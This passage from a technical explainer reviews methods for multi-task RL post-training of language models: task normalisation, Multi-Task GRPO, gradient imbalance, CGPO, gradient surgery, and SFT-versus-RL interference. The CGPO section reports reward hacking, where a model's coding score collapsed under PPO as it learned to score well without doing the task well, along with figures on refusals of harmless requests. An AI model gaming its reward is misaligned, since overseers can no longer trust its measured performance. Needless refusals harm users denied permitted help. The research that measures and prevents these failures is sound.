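A second step adjusts for difficulty. It multiplies positive advantages by $w = e^{0.5-\hat p}$ and divides negative ones by $w$, where $\hat p$ is roughly the share of responses that succeeded. If one response in eight succeeds, $w$ is about 1.45, so the rare success counts for more and the failures for less.

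On six long-document benchmarks, GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score from 53.0 to 62.2, and the two changes together raised it only slightly further, to 63.0. Normalisation did not change the number of prompts from each task. Summarisation supplied only 120 of the 22,965 prompts, so even with advantages of equal size it would contribute about 0.5% of the total.

### Prompts that teach nothing

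When every response to a prompt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero. If each of $G$ responses succeeds independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | All rewards agree, 8 responses | All rewards agree, 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | almost never |
| 80% or 20% | 17% | almost never |
| 95% or 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 99% or 1% | 92% | 53% |

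Suppose two tasks each supply half of the prompts, and the model succeeds 50% of the time on one and 5% of the time on the other. With eight responses per prompt, the first task supplies about 75% of the prompts that produce a gradient. This imbalance matters because the model most needs to improve on the second task. It would matter little if the model had already mastered that task.

Tasks with finely graded rewards avoid the problem because a reward model almost never gives eight poems exactly the same score. In a mixture of poetry prompts and factual questions, poetry prompts therefore make up a growing share of the useful prompts as the model learns to answer the questions correctly.

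DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards prompts whose sampled responses all receive the same reward and samples new prompts until the batch is full. This avoids wasting part of each update, but the batch still contains three useful prompts from the first task for every one from the second.

### Multi-Task GRPO

In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) adjust the task mixture during training and make the useful part of each batch match it. A high average can hide a task on which the model has barely improved, so they aim for a high average while limiting the difference in reward between any two tasks. In the strictest version, which allows no difference, training maximises the reward on whichever task is currently worst.

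The method uses each task's average reward $J_k$ to find the weakest task. It can't use GRPO's own objective, which can be zero both when every response is right and when every response is wrong. Setting the weights by reward alone worked badly. Nearly all the weight moved to the worst task and stayed there until another task became worse, so the model got almost no practice on the others.

Ramesh and colleagues therefore added a measure of progress, $I_k$, which is the change in task $k$'s GRPO objective after the latest update. They combine the two and adjust a number $\xi_k$ for each task:

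$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k, \qquad \xi_k \leftarrow \xi_k - \beta\, z_k\Big(s_k - \sum_j z_j s_j\Big), \qquad z_k = \frac{e^{\xi_k}}{\sum_j e^{\xi_j}}.$$

The weight $z_k$ is the share of the batch that task $k$ should have, and $\beta$ sets how fast the weights change. A task gains weight when its $s_k$ is below the weighted average, either because its reward is low or because it has stopped improving. A larger $\lambda$ makes low reward matter more than slow progress.

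A sampler then turns the weights into a batch:

1. It sets a quota of useful prompts for each task, based on the weights.
2. It draws extra prompts from tasks that often produce identical rewards. If 66% of a task's prompts were useless in recent batches, it draws about three for each one it needs. The extra sampling stops at a factor of five.
3. It generates responses and discards the prompts whose rewards all agree.
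4. It draws more prompts for any task below its quota, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The first experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three kinds of puzzle. Countdown requires arithmetic that reaches a target number, Zebra puzzles require logical deduction, and the ARC tasks require inferring a rule from three examples. One experiment used a medium version of each puzzle, and another used easy, medium and hard versions, for nine tasks in total. Across the two experiments, Multi-Task GRPO beat GRPO on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points and DAPO by about 6.

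With nine tasks, increasing $\lambda$ raised the score on the worst task but lowered the average, so a developer has to decide how much average performance to give up. At low values of $\lambda$, the model did worse on easy tasks than with DAPO and better on hard ones. The highest $\lambda$ reached 46.3% on the worst task, compared with 41.1% for the best run that trained on the puzzle types one after another.

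In a third experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, ARC and science questions. They report a worst-task gain of 12.6% over DAPO. Their method reached DAPO's final worst-task accuracy of 25.0% in about 5.5 hours, while DAPO took 13.3 hours, so its faster learning more than made up for the time spent on extra sampling.

The sampler seems to matter as much as the weights. Without it, the method kept raising the weight on ARC, but ARC made up a smaller share of the useful prompts than it did with the sampler. The evidence for the progress measure is more mixed. In the three-task experiment, a simple penalty that kept the weights closer to equal gave similar worst-task accuracy and higher average accuracy, but did worse on ARC. With nine tasks, the progress measure did better.

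The method also depends on rewards being comparable across tasks. In the puzzle experiments, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. If a developer added a poetry task with an average reward model score of 3, the method would treat poetry as the strongest task and cut its weight. Even accuracies are only roughly comparable, since 40% may be excellent on one set of problems and poor on another. Ramesh and colleagues leave rewards without a fixed check to future work.

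### Gradients of unequal size

Tasks can have very different gradients even with equal numbers of prompts and the same reward scale. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, demonstrated this with three instruction-tuned models, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They trained each model with GRPO on two mixtures:

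- **Four domains:** programming contests, Countdown, MATH (competition mathematics) and FinQA (questions about financial tables and text).
- **Mathematics only:** DeepScaleR (hard problems), MATH and basic arithmetic.

The researchers sampled every task with equal probability, regardless of dataset size, and used the same three possible scores for each task (0, 0.1 or 1).

Measuring a gradient's length takes some care. A batch gives only a noisy estimate $\hat g$ of the true gradient $g$, and noise makes the estimate longer on average:

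$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 = \|g\|^2 + \frac{\text{variance of one sample}}{\text{batch size}}.$$

A task with noisy gradients could therefore appear to dominate when it does not. Wu and colleagues split each batch in half, calculated a gradient from each half and took their inner product. Because the noise in the two halves is independent, it averages out. To save computation, they did this only for the model's last attention block, but when they checked the first and middle blocks in the smaller Qwen model, the same tasks ranked highest.

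In the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient for code was up to 15 times as large as for MATH. In the mathematics mixture, the squared gradient for arithmetic was up to 33 times as large as for the other tasks. The gradients themselves differ by the square roots of these figures, up to about 3.9 and 5.7 times. Using one learning rate for all tasks is then like training arithmetic with a learning rate up to 5.7 times as high as the others'.

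This would be reasonable if the tasks with large gradients were also improving most. To check, the researchers measured each task's learning gain, its average reward over the next stretch of training minus its average over the previous stretch. Code had the largest gradients in the four-domain mixture but one of the smallest gains. Arithmetic improved early, but in the second half of training it had the smallest gains and still had the largest gradients.

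For example, suppose a task's loss is $\tfrac{c}{2}x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the best parameter value and $c$ measures how sharply the loss curves. The squared gradient is $c^2x^2$, which is $2c$ times the remaining loss. Within one task, a larger gradient means more left to learn. But if two tasks have the same amount left to learn and one has 33 times the curvature, its squared gradient is 33 times as large. Wu and colleagues generalize this argument to losses that meet certain smoothness conditions. Language model training may not meet them, so the argument makes the mismatch between gradient size and remaining loss unsurprising but doesn't prove its cause.

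### Sampling large-gradient tasks more often

The researchers also tested whether gradient length could be used to decide how often to sample each task. If tasks with large gradients have the most to gain, sampling them more often should raise the average score. They set each task's sampling probability according to its gradient length, with a minimum of 10%.

| Model | Mixture | Equal sampling | More from large-gradient tasks |
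|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | Four domains | 52.37 | 50.46 |
| Qwen 3B | Mathematics | 63.33 | 64.20 |
| Llama 3B | Four domains | 46.62 | 46.12 |
| Llama 3B | Mathematics | 55.60 | 55.20 |
| Qwen 7B | Four domains | 61.97 | 60.48 |
| Qwen 7B | Mathematics | 69.67 | 66.00 |

The average fell in five of the six comparisons. In the 7-billion-parameter model's four-domain run, code rose from 49.2 to 50.7, but Countdown fell from 59.0 to 53.0. The exception was the smaller Qwen model's mathematics run, but it does not support using gradient size either. Its arithmetic score stayed at 98.0, and the whole improvement came from MATH, which rose from 58.0 to 61.2.

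Most of these differences are too small to show that the method does harm. When the researchers used a setting that left the sampling almost equal, the Llama model's four-domain average was 43.69, nearly three points below its score with equal sampling. Runs with almost the same mixture can apparently differ by that much. Wu and colleagues claim only that gradient size is an unreliable guide to learning gains, and the results support that claim.

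The test increased the imbalance, so it can't show how much a model would gain from removing it. A direct test would shrink the large gradients and compare the results. The researchers suggest such corrections, which have precedents in computer vision, but did not try one.

### Explanations ruled out

Wu and colleagues looked for a training statistic that would explain the differences in gradient size between tasks. They considered the size of the advantages, since each advantage multiplies a response's gradient. Larger advantages went with larger gradients within a task, but this relationship did not hold across tasks. FinQA had much larger gradients than MATH at the same average advantage.

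Difficulty did not explain the pattern either. Gradients shrank as a task's reward rose, but tasks with similar rewards could have very different gradients. Nor did length. FinQA had both long prompts, at 1,162 tokens on average, and large gradients, but arithmetic had the largest gradients in its mixture and the shortest prompts, at 105 tokens. Response length showed no consistent relationship, as expected when the training loss averages over tokens. (Length matters more in some forms of distillation, where tasks with long responses supply more of the training signal.)

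The researchers conclude that the imbalance comes from inherent differences between tasks, but this does little to explain it. Part of the cause may be how closely the gradients of individual responses agree, which they did not measure. A task's gradient is the average of these gradients, so it is large when they point in similar directions and small when they partly cancel. They may agree more on basic arithmetic problems, which closely resemble one another, than on competition problems, which call for many different methods.

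These findings also show a limit of reward normalisation. The task-level normalisation in *GoLongRL* is based on the argument that a task's gradient grows in proportion to the spread of its rewards. If the same advantage produces a much larger gradient in FinQA than in MATH, equalising the advantages will leave FinQA dominant.

### Separate settings for each task

An earlier method, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), gave each task its own training settings. Xu and colleagues at Meta introduced it in 2024 and tested it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They sorted prompts into general chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, user engagement, and harmful requests. (*Boosting Multi-Domain Reasoning of LLMs via Curvature-Guided Policy Optimization*, by Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes an unrelated method with the same initials that deals with gradients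 that oppose each other.)

Each task used one of three reward models, for helpfulness, engagement or safety. The team also added a set of pass-or-fail checks, which they called a mixture of judges, for the known weaknesses of the reward models. The checks included matching the final answer for mathematics, running tests for code, comparing factual claims with verified data, and detecting refusals of harmless requests. A response that failed any check for its task received no reward, however highly the reward model scored it.

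CGPO also set a separate limit on how far the model could move from its starting point on each task. In the version based on policy gradients, the reward was

$$\tilde R = \max\left\{1 - \frac{\log\big(\pi_\theta(o\mid q)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)\big)}{\mathrm{KL}_{\max}},\; 0\right\} \times R_{\text{calib}}$$

for responses that passed every check. The reward shrinks as the response becomes more likely than it was under the reference model, and reaches zero at the limit $\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$. Mathematics, code and instruction following had loose limits and more responses per prompt, because their checks were reliable and the model had to search for correct answers. General chat had a tighter limit and fewer responses, because it lacked precise checks and depended less on exploration.

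The comparison run used PPO, an older RL method, with a single reward model trained on all the preference data.

| Measure | Starting model | PPO | CGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no worked examples (HumanEval) | 15% | 0.6% | 76% |
| Coding, four worked examples (HumanEval) | 70% | 66% | 71% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 44% | 46% | 48% |
| Difficult chat prompts (Arena-Hard) | 18.8 | 24.3 | 31.2 |
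| Unsafe responses | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 16% | 12% | 4% |

After its coding score collapsed under PPO, the model still solved 66% of the problems when it saw worked examples, so it had not lost the ability to program. Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well. When they removed only the judges from CGPO, its coding score without examples also fell sharply after about 180 steps. The judges therefore prevented the collapse, and separate reward models and limits were not enough without them. The team did not test those separate settings with the judges held constant, so their contribution to the other gains is unclear. CGPO's policy-gradient version refused fewer harmless requests but gave more unsafe responses.

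CGPO gave each task a weight $\rho_k$, fixed in advance, and updated the model along the weighted sum of the task gradients, $\sum_k \rho_k g_k$. The weights did not correct for differences in gradient size, so a task with large gradients could still dominate the sum.

Later methods adjust some of these settings during training. Multi-Task GRPO adjusts each task's share of the batch as rewards and progress change. *ASTOR* (2026), a method for training one model on several coding tasks, estimates how useful each task currently is and uses the estimate to set the task's share of each batch. It also uses the estimate to set the strength of the regularisation for each task, which restrains how far the model moves. Reducing a task's share of the batch can offset a large gradient only indirectly, by giving the model less practice on that task.

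## When tasks pull the parameters in opposite directions

A task with a large gradient slows learning on the other tasks even when it doesn't oppose them. If it does oppose them, a joint step can make the model worse at them. Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, meaning the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. A small step along either gradient alone then lowers the other task's reward. In mixed training the model steps along the sum of the gradients, so the change in each task's reward also depends on that task's own gradient.

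### What a joint step does to each task

Suppose the model takes a step of size $\eta$ along $g_1 + g_2$, the sum of two tasks' gradients. For a small step, the first task's reward changes by

$$J_1\big(\theta + \eta(g_1+g_2)\big) - J_1(\theta) = \eta\big(\|g_1\|^2 + g_1\cdot g_2\big) + O(\eta^2).$$

*Harmony in Diversity* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same expansion to the separate prompts in a batch. The squared length $\|g_1\|^2$ measures the task's gain from its own gradient, and the inner product measures how much the other task's gradient adds to or subtracts from that gain. The last term accounts for curvature, which matters little when the step is small.

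The first task therefore gets worse only if the inner product is negative and larger in size than $\|g_1\|^2$. In terms of the angle $\phi$ between the gradients, the condition is

$$\cos\phi < -\frac{\|g_1\|}{\|g_2\|}.$$

To first order, a gradient descent step on the summed loss of two tasks can worsen only the task with the shorter gradient, because the cosine between the two gradients can't be lower than −1. Conflicting gradients therefore harm a task only if they also differ in length.

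For example, let the poem's gradient be $(3, 0)$ and the factual question's $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Their lengths are 3 and 1, and their inner product is −1.8. A step along their sum, $(2.4, 0.8)$, changes the poem's reward by $9 - 1.8 = +7.2$ and the question's by $1 - 1.8 = -0.8$ per unit of step size. If the poem's gradient were $(1, 0)$ instead, the angle would be the same, but both rewards would rise by 0.4.

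### Gradient surgery

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed removing the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them up. Their method, PCGrad, works as follows on the example:

1. It computes each task's gradient separately and takes the inner product. If this is zero or positive, it leaves the gradients alone. Here it is −1.8.
2. It subtracts from the poem's gradient the part that points against the question's: $g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2 = (3, 0) + 1.8\,(-0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, 1.44)$.
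3. It does the same to the question's gradient, using the poem's original one: $g_2' = (-0.6, 0.8) + 0.2\,(3, 0) = (0, 0.8)$.
4. It adds the two results to get $(1.92, 2.24)$.

| Update | Direction | Change for the poem | Change for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2.4, 0.8) | +7.2 | −0.8 |
| After surgery | (1.92, 2.24) | +5.76 | +0.64 |

Each altered gradient is perpendicular to the other task's original gradient, so it no longer affects that task to first order. Each task's own loss still falls in proportion to $\|g_k\|^2\sin^2\phi$, which is positive unless the gradients are exactly opposed. With more than two tasks, PCGrad compares each gradient with the others in random order and repeats the subtraction wherever they conflict.

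Both rows of the table have a total gain of 6.4, so surgery here only moves reward from the poem to the question. The surgery update is also longer than the plain sum. If a developer scaled both updates to the same length, the plain sum would raise the total reward more, because it is that reward's gradient.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, proved that PCGrad is equivalent to changing the task weights at every step. In the example, PCGrad's update of $(1.92, 2.24)$ equals 1.2 times the poem's gradient plus 2.8 times the question's. PCGrad thus partly corrects gradient imbalance, because it raises the weight of the shorter gradient more.

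Yu, Kumar and colleagues argued that conflict does harm when combined with a large difference in gradient length and a sharply curving loss. The first-order estimate then exaggerates the gain on the dominant task and understates the harm to the other. For two tasks, they proved that surgery gives a lower total loss after one step if all three effects are strong enough and the step is large enough. The example here doesn't meet their conditions, which rule out cases where surgery lengthens the update. On simulated robot tasks, they reported success rates more than 30 percentage points higher than those of earlier approaches.

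### Mathematics and chat in turn

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to RL on language models in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three domains with different kinds of reward, without prior SFT.

| Domain | Prompts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8,523 | 1 for a correct final answer, otherwise 0 |
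| General chat | 7,544 | Score from a reward model |
| Instruction following | 7,930 | Share of checkable constraints met |

Cai and colleagues first trained Qwen on mathematics and chat one after the other, in both orders, and compared the results with training on each domain alone and on an equal mixture of the two. Training used a version of GRPO with eight responses per prompt and two passes through each domain's prompts. Each score below is an average over three benchmarks. The chat average can be very low because one of its benchmarks runs from −100 to 100.

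| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Equal mixture | 58.9 | 38.0 |

When the model was trained on chat and mathematics one after the other, the second stage lowered its score on the first task, especially when chat came first. The chat score fell from 47.9 to 41.0 during mathematics training, while the mathematics score fell only from 61.3 to 60.0 during chat training.

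The first stage also limited what the model learned in the second. A model trained on mathematics and then chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than the chat-only model. For the model trained on chat first, Cai and colleagues report a shortfall of 1.3 points on mathematics, but the scores in their table differ by 0.9.

Cai and colleagues explain the difference between the two training orders by entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy usually fell during mathematics training and rose during chat training. A model trained on mathematics first therefore starts the chat stage with less varied responses, so it has fewer differences between them to learn from under GRPO. A model trained on chat first explores more during mathematics training. They recommend training high-entropy domains first. The entropy curves fit this account, but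 they did not hold entropy constant to test it.

The length of each stage also mattered. Four passes over the chat data followed by two over the mathematics data gave 61.6 on mathematics and 47.2 on chat, about level with both single-domain models in the table. Four passes over each gave lower scores, 60.0 on mathematics and 40.3 on chat.

The first-stage reward also affected how much mathematical ability the model kept during chat training. When the reward depended only on correct answers, the mathematics score dropped sharply. The score held up better when the model also had to present its reasoning and response in a fixed order.

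A third stage of training on instruction following reduced performance further. When it came after chat and then mathematics, the chat score ended at 31.5. When it came after mathematics and then chat, the chat score ended at 20.3 and the mathematics score at just 0.9.

### Surgery inside each module

The model trained on the equal mixture in the table had as many training steps as the two sequential stages together, so it trained on each domain's prompts as often as the single-domain models did. Too little training on either domain therefore doesn't explain why it scored 2.4 points lower on mathematics and 9.9 lower on chat. Cai and colleagues also tried mixtures with 10% and 90% mathematics. Mathematics scores rose with the share of mathematics prompts, but even at 90% the model scored below the one trained on mathematics alone.

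When they measured the gradients during mixed training, mathematics and chat often conflicted, and how much they conflicted varied between the network's modules. These include attention layers, which move information between tokens, feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through. The inner product for the whole network is the sum of the modules' inner products:

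$$g_1\cdot g_2 = \sum_m g_1^{(m)}\cdot g_2^{(m)}.$$

Modular Gradient Surgery runs PCGrad's test and subtraction separately in each module, whereas ordinary surgery tests the inner product of the two tasks' gradients summed over all modules. If the inner product is +5 in one module and −4 in another, the total is +1 and ordinary surgery leaves the second module's conflict in place. If the values are +4 and −5, the total is −1 and ordinary surgery alters the gradients in both modules, including the one where the tasks agree.

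The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks, which also cover instruction following, general knowledge and logic.

| Model | Training domains | Plain mixing | Whole-model surgery | Modular surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Mathematics, chat | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen | Mathematics, chat | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama | All three | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| Qwen | All three | 44.6 | 43.0 | 45.0 |

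With two training domains, modular surgery beat standard multi-task RL by 4.3 points on Llama and 4.5 on Qwen. Whole-model surgery gained almost as much, so working module by module added little there. Working module by module mattered more with three domains, where whole-model surgery did worse than plain mixing on Qwen.

The average gain on Qwen also comes mostly from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which accounts for about three of the 4.5 points. In this benchmark, a judge compares the model's responses with GPT-4's. Plain mixing won 26.2% of the comparisons, modular surgery 59.3% and the chat-only model 57.2%. When instruction following was added as a third domain, plain mixing averaged 49.3 on chat, slightly above modular surgery's 48.2, and the overall gain shrank to 0.4 points. The new domain may have helped with chat, or the plain two-domain run may have been unlucky, but the paper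 gives only one score for each setting, which isn't enough to tell. On Llama, the gain with three domains was still 5.3 points.

The researchers also left one kind of module at a time out of the surgery. Leaving out the normalisation layers sharply lowered performance in both mathematics and chat, even though these layers hold the fewest parameters. The subtractions took only about 163 seconds of a 30-hour run. The system has to store a gradient for each task, so the extra memory grows with the number of tasks, but it can be spread over many processors.

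### Whether the conflict is sampling noise

Gradient surgery acts on gradients estimated from a batch, and a negative inner product in one batch may be sampling noise. Two random directions in a very large space are nearly perpendicular, and their inner product is slightly negative half the time. In *GUPO*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of individual prompts within ordinary GRPO batches and found that 262 of 563 pairs conflicted, or 46.5%, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. A domain's gradient is less noisy because it averages over many prompts, but a negative inner product alone is still weak evidence that two domains conflict.

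Independent noise can also hide a real conflict, because it lengthens both gradients without changing their average inner product. If each estimate were ten times as long as the true gradient, a true cosine of −0.6 would appear as about −0.006, and surgery would remove less than 1% of each gradient. Splitting each batch in half, as Wu and colleagues did to measure gradient length, would give a less biased estimate of the cosine.

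Guo and colleagues made one GRPO update with each of several batches, always starting from the same model. Batches whose gradients conflicted most tended to improve the model less on validation data, and some made it worse. However, a noisy batch would produce both more conflicts and a worse update, so conflict may not have been the cause. Their method gives less weight to prompts whose gradients are uncertain, whether or not those gradients conflict.

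A control experiment by Yu, Luo and colleagues provides better evidence. Their method, MCPO, splits responses into segments and finds which pairs have gradients that support or oppose each other. It then adds a training term that raises the gradient inner products of supporting pairs relative to those of opposing pairs. With Qwen3-8B on five domains, MCPO raised the average score from 52.66 to 56.58. When they shuffled the measured relations among the candidate pairs, the score fell to 49.66, although shuffling should have made no difference if the relations had been pure noise.

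### Conflict and lasting harm

The harm from a conflict may fade later, as in the earlier two-parameter example. Yu, Luo and colleagues also saw conflicts reverse while training with MCPO. Science and safety mostly conflicted at first but mostly supported each other after about step 270.

Training on one task can also harm another even when their gradients show little overall conflict. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The mathematics score was 66.49 after the mathematics stage, 59.90 after question answering and 57.66 after creative writing. When they trained on all four domains together, the whole-model cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero, because steady conflict in some modules largely cancelled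 steady agreement in others.

Curvature offers another explanation. If later training moves the parameters by $\delta$, the loss on mathematics changes by

$$\Delta L = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \bar H\,\delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the mathematics loss before the move and $\bar H$ is a weighted average of its curvature along the way. Once mathematics training has converged, $g$ is close to zero. The first term is then small whichever way the parameters move, and the damage comes from the second. A move of 0.1 in a direction with curvature 100 adds 0.5 to the loss, while the same move in a direction with curvature 1 adds only 0.005. The later task can therefore do damage without its gradient ever opposing that of mathematics.

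Ding and colleagues tested this account by identifying parts of the network that both domains used, that question-answering training had changed a lot, and that the two domains had pushed in opposite directions. Restoring 9.8% of the network to its earlier values, with no further training, recovered 57.4% of the mathematics accuracy lost during the question-answering stage. Question-answering performance fell by only 0.13 points.

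At the end of mathematics training, the loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as sharply along these selected changes as along random changes of the same size. But at two later checkpoints, the curvature along the selected changes was negative, so the measurements only partly support the explanation.

A short extra round of mathematics training at the end repaired most of the damage, raising the mathematics score from 57.66 to 66.04, close to the 66.84 of a model trained on mathematics alone. Creative writing fell by about half a point, and the other two domains rose slightly. These are single runs, but the gain of more than eight points is much larger than the differences between most of the methods compared. Since a short final round can recover this much, there is less reason to prevent every conflict during training.

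### Trade-offs that surgery rules out

Surgery can also block changes that a developer would want. Suppose the poem's gradient is $(3, 0)$ and the question's is $(-1, 0)$. Updating with the plain sum raises the poem's reward by 6 and lowers the question's by 2. PCGrad reduces both gradients to zero, so it makes no update. A developer who weights the two tasks equally would accept the plain step, since it raises the total reward by 4.

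Yu, Kumar and colleagues proved that, for two tasks with convex losses, PCGrad ends either at the best total loss or at a point where the two tasks' gradients point in exactly opposite directions. They expected batch noise to keep training from getting stuck there. But PCGrad still slows progress where the gradients are nearly opposed.

Where the two tasks' gradients point in exactly opposite directions, no small step improves both tasks, so stopping there is reasonable if neither may get worse. But there may be many such points, and where the model stops depends on where training started and which batches it drew, not on how much the developer values each task. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, and that its need for a random order of tasks suggests that removing the conflicting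 part of a gradient isn't always right.

Yu, Luo and colleagues worry that gradient surgery can reduce transfer between domains. Each domain's gradient is a sum over many pieces of reasoning, some of which help the other domain while others hurt it. For example, a mathematics solution may contain planning that helps with code, as well as algebra that doesn't. When surgery subtracts part of a whole domain's gradient, it can weaken the helpful pieces along with the harmful ones. MCPO's gains are consistent with this argument, but they don't show how much transfer surgery loses.

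### Comparisons with well-tuned mixing

Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad and several similar methods with adding up the task losses. When training on the plain sum, they used common single-task techniques such as dropout, penalties on large parameters and early stopping. None of the other methods consistently beat the plain sum across image classification, street-scene recognition and simulated robot control. The robot result contradicted earlier reports that PCGrad did better. Kurin and colleagues attribute at least part of the earlier gap to a baseline trained without normalised rewards.

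Surgery was also much slower in their experiments. With 50 robot tasks, a plain run took about 15 hours and PCGrad took more than a week. The slowdown looks far smaller in Cai and colleagues' runs because they had only two or three domains, and because much of the time in RL on language models goes to generating responses.

*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reached a similar conclusion on language and vision tasks. Plain training with well-chosen fixed task weights matched the specialized optimization methods, and the paper reports that poorly tuned baselines had made those methods look better than they were. However, searching for good weights took a lot of compute. *AutoScale* (2025) treats this search as the main open problem for plain weighting, since even the more efficient searches need several training runs.

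Hu and colleagues found that weighted sums also have a theoretical limit: in a linear network, the sums can miss some of the possible trade-offs between tasks, a failure the researchers call gradient disagreement. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* acknowledges this kind of limit but does not find it to be a problem in practice.

Most of this evidence comes from supervised learning with networks much smaller than today's language models. Yu, Luo and colleagues provide a more direct test by rerunning Modular Gradient Surgery as a baseline for MCPO. They trained on mathematics, code, science, tool use and safety, and averaged each score over three runs.

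| Model | Plain GRPO | GRPO with modular surgery | Plain DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.71 | 49.80 | 49.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.40 | 52.57 | 52.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.18 | 42.75 | not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.93 | 31.68 | not given |

Gradient surgery improved three of the four models by 1.1 to 2.6 points and made almost no difference to Llama, for which Cai and colleagues had found a large gain. On the two Qwen3 models, the improvement was about the size of the variation between runs. DAPO, the GRPO variant that replaces prompts whose responses all score the same, did just as well without separating the tasks' gradients.

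The comparison has two weaknesses. Yu, Luo and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. They also used fixed checks for rewards in all five domains, so their rerun did not cover the setting where Cai and colleagues saw their biggest gains, which was chat scored by a reward model.

The rerun also included Multi-Task GRPO, which changes each task's share of the batch but does not modify the gradients. It scored 49.85 on Qwen3-4B and 52.97 on Qwen3-8B, about the same as surgery. We would expect similar scores if surgery helps mainly by changing the task weights, as Kurin and colleagues' proof suggests. A direct test would replace surgery with fixed weights tuned for the same mixture. Cai and colleagues came closest by testing three proportions of mathematics to chat, but they did not tune the weights further.

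## Whether reinforcement learning interferes less than imitation

Cai and colleagues found that mathematics and chat conflicted under RL, but other researchers argue that conflict between tasks is mainly a problem of imitation. Zhu and colleagues make the most complete argument for this in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*. In their experiments, training on one task after another with SFT hurt performance on the other tasks, while the gains from RL accumulated. They found a large difference, but their explanation for it is less convincing, and the result doesn't show that RL avoids conflict between every pair of tasks.

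### Four domains in four stages

The experiments used two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which had already learned to reason at length by imitating a larger model. The domains were mathematics, science, coding, and logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A fixed check could score the answers in all four domains.

In the first experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for the smaller model, either on all the domains mixed together or on one domain at a time, in the order mathematics, science, coding, logic. For SFT, the model imitated reasoning written by other models. For RL, they used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and no KL penalty. The table shows accuracy in percent.

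| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Mixed SFT | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Staged SFT | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Mixed RL | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| Staged RL | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

Staged SFT lowered all four scores, while staged RL raised them. Mixed SFT did no harm, so a single set of parameters could learn all four domains by imitation, and the damage in staged SFT came from training on the domains in turn.

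The logic score fell from 31% to 9% even though logic was the last stage, so the fall is not ordinary forgetting. SFT on logic alone raised the score to 35%, while SFT on mathematics alone cut it to 15% and on science alone to 10%. The earlier stages may therefore have done damage that the logic stage did not repair. Logic accounts for most of the 23% average decline that Zhu and colleagues report for staged SFT, as the other three scores fell by about 7% on average.

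They also tested each single-domain model on the three domains it had not trained on. SFT lowered these scores by 5.1 points on average, and RL raised them by 2.3. The harm from SFT was again uneven. More than half of the net loss came from lower logic scores after training on mathematics and on science, while SFT on coding did no net harm. RL lowered only one of the twelve scores, by 0.4 points.

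Training all the parameters instead of add-ons produced the same contrast. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the logic score fell from 62% to 46% after staged SFT but rose to 66% after staged RL.

However, the SFT and RL runs used different datasets for mathematics and coding, and the learning rate for SFT was more than three times as high. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) cut the SFT learning rate to a tenth. This reduced forgetting, but the model learned the new task less well, even with ten passes through the data instead of two. The learning rate may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

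### Small updates in unrelated directions

Zhu and colleagues looked for the cause in the parameter updates, meaning the differences between the parameters after and before training.

| Measure | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an update | 7.4 | 0.03 |
| Parameters that changed by more than 0.00001 | 93% | 20% |
| Typical size of the cosine between two domains' updates | 0.1 to 1 | 0.00001 |

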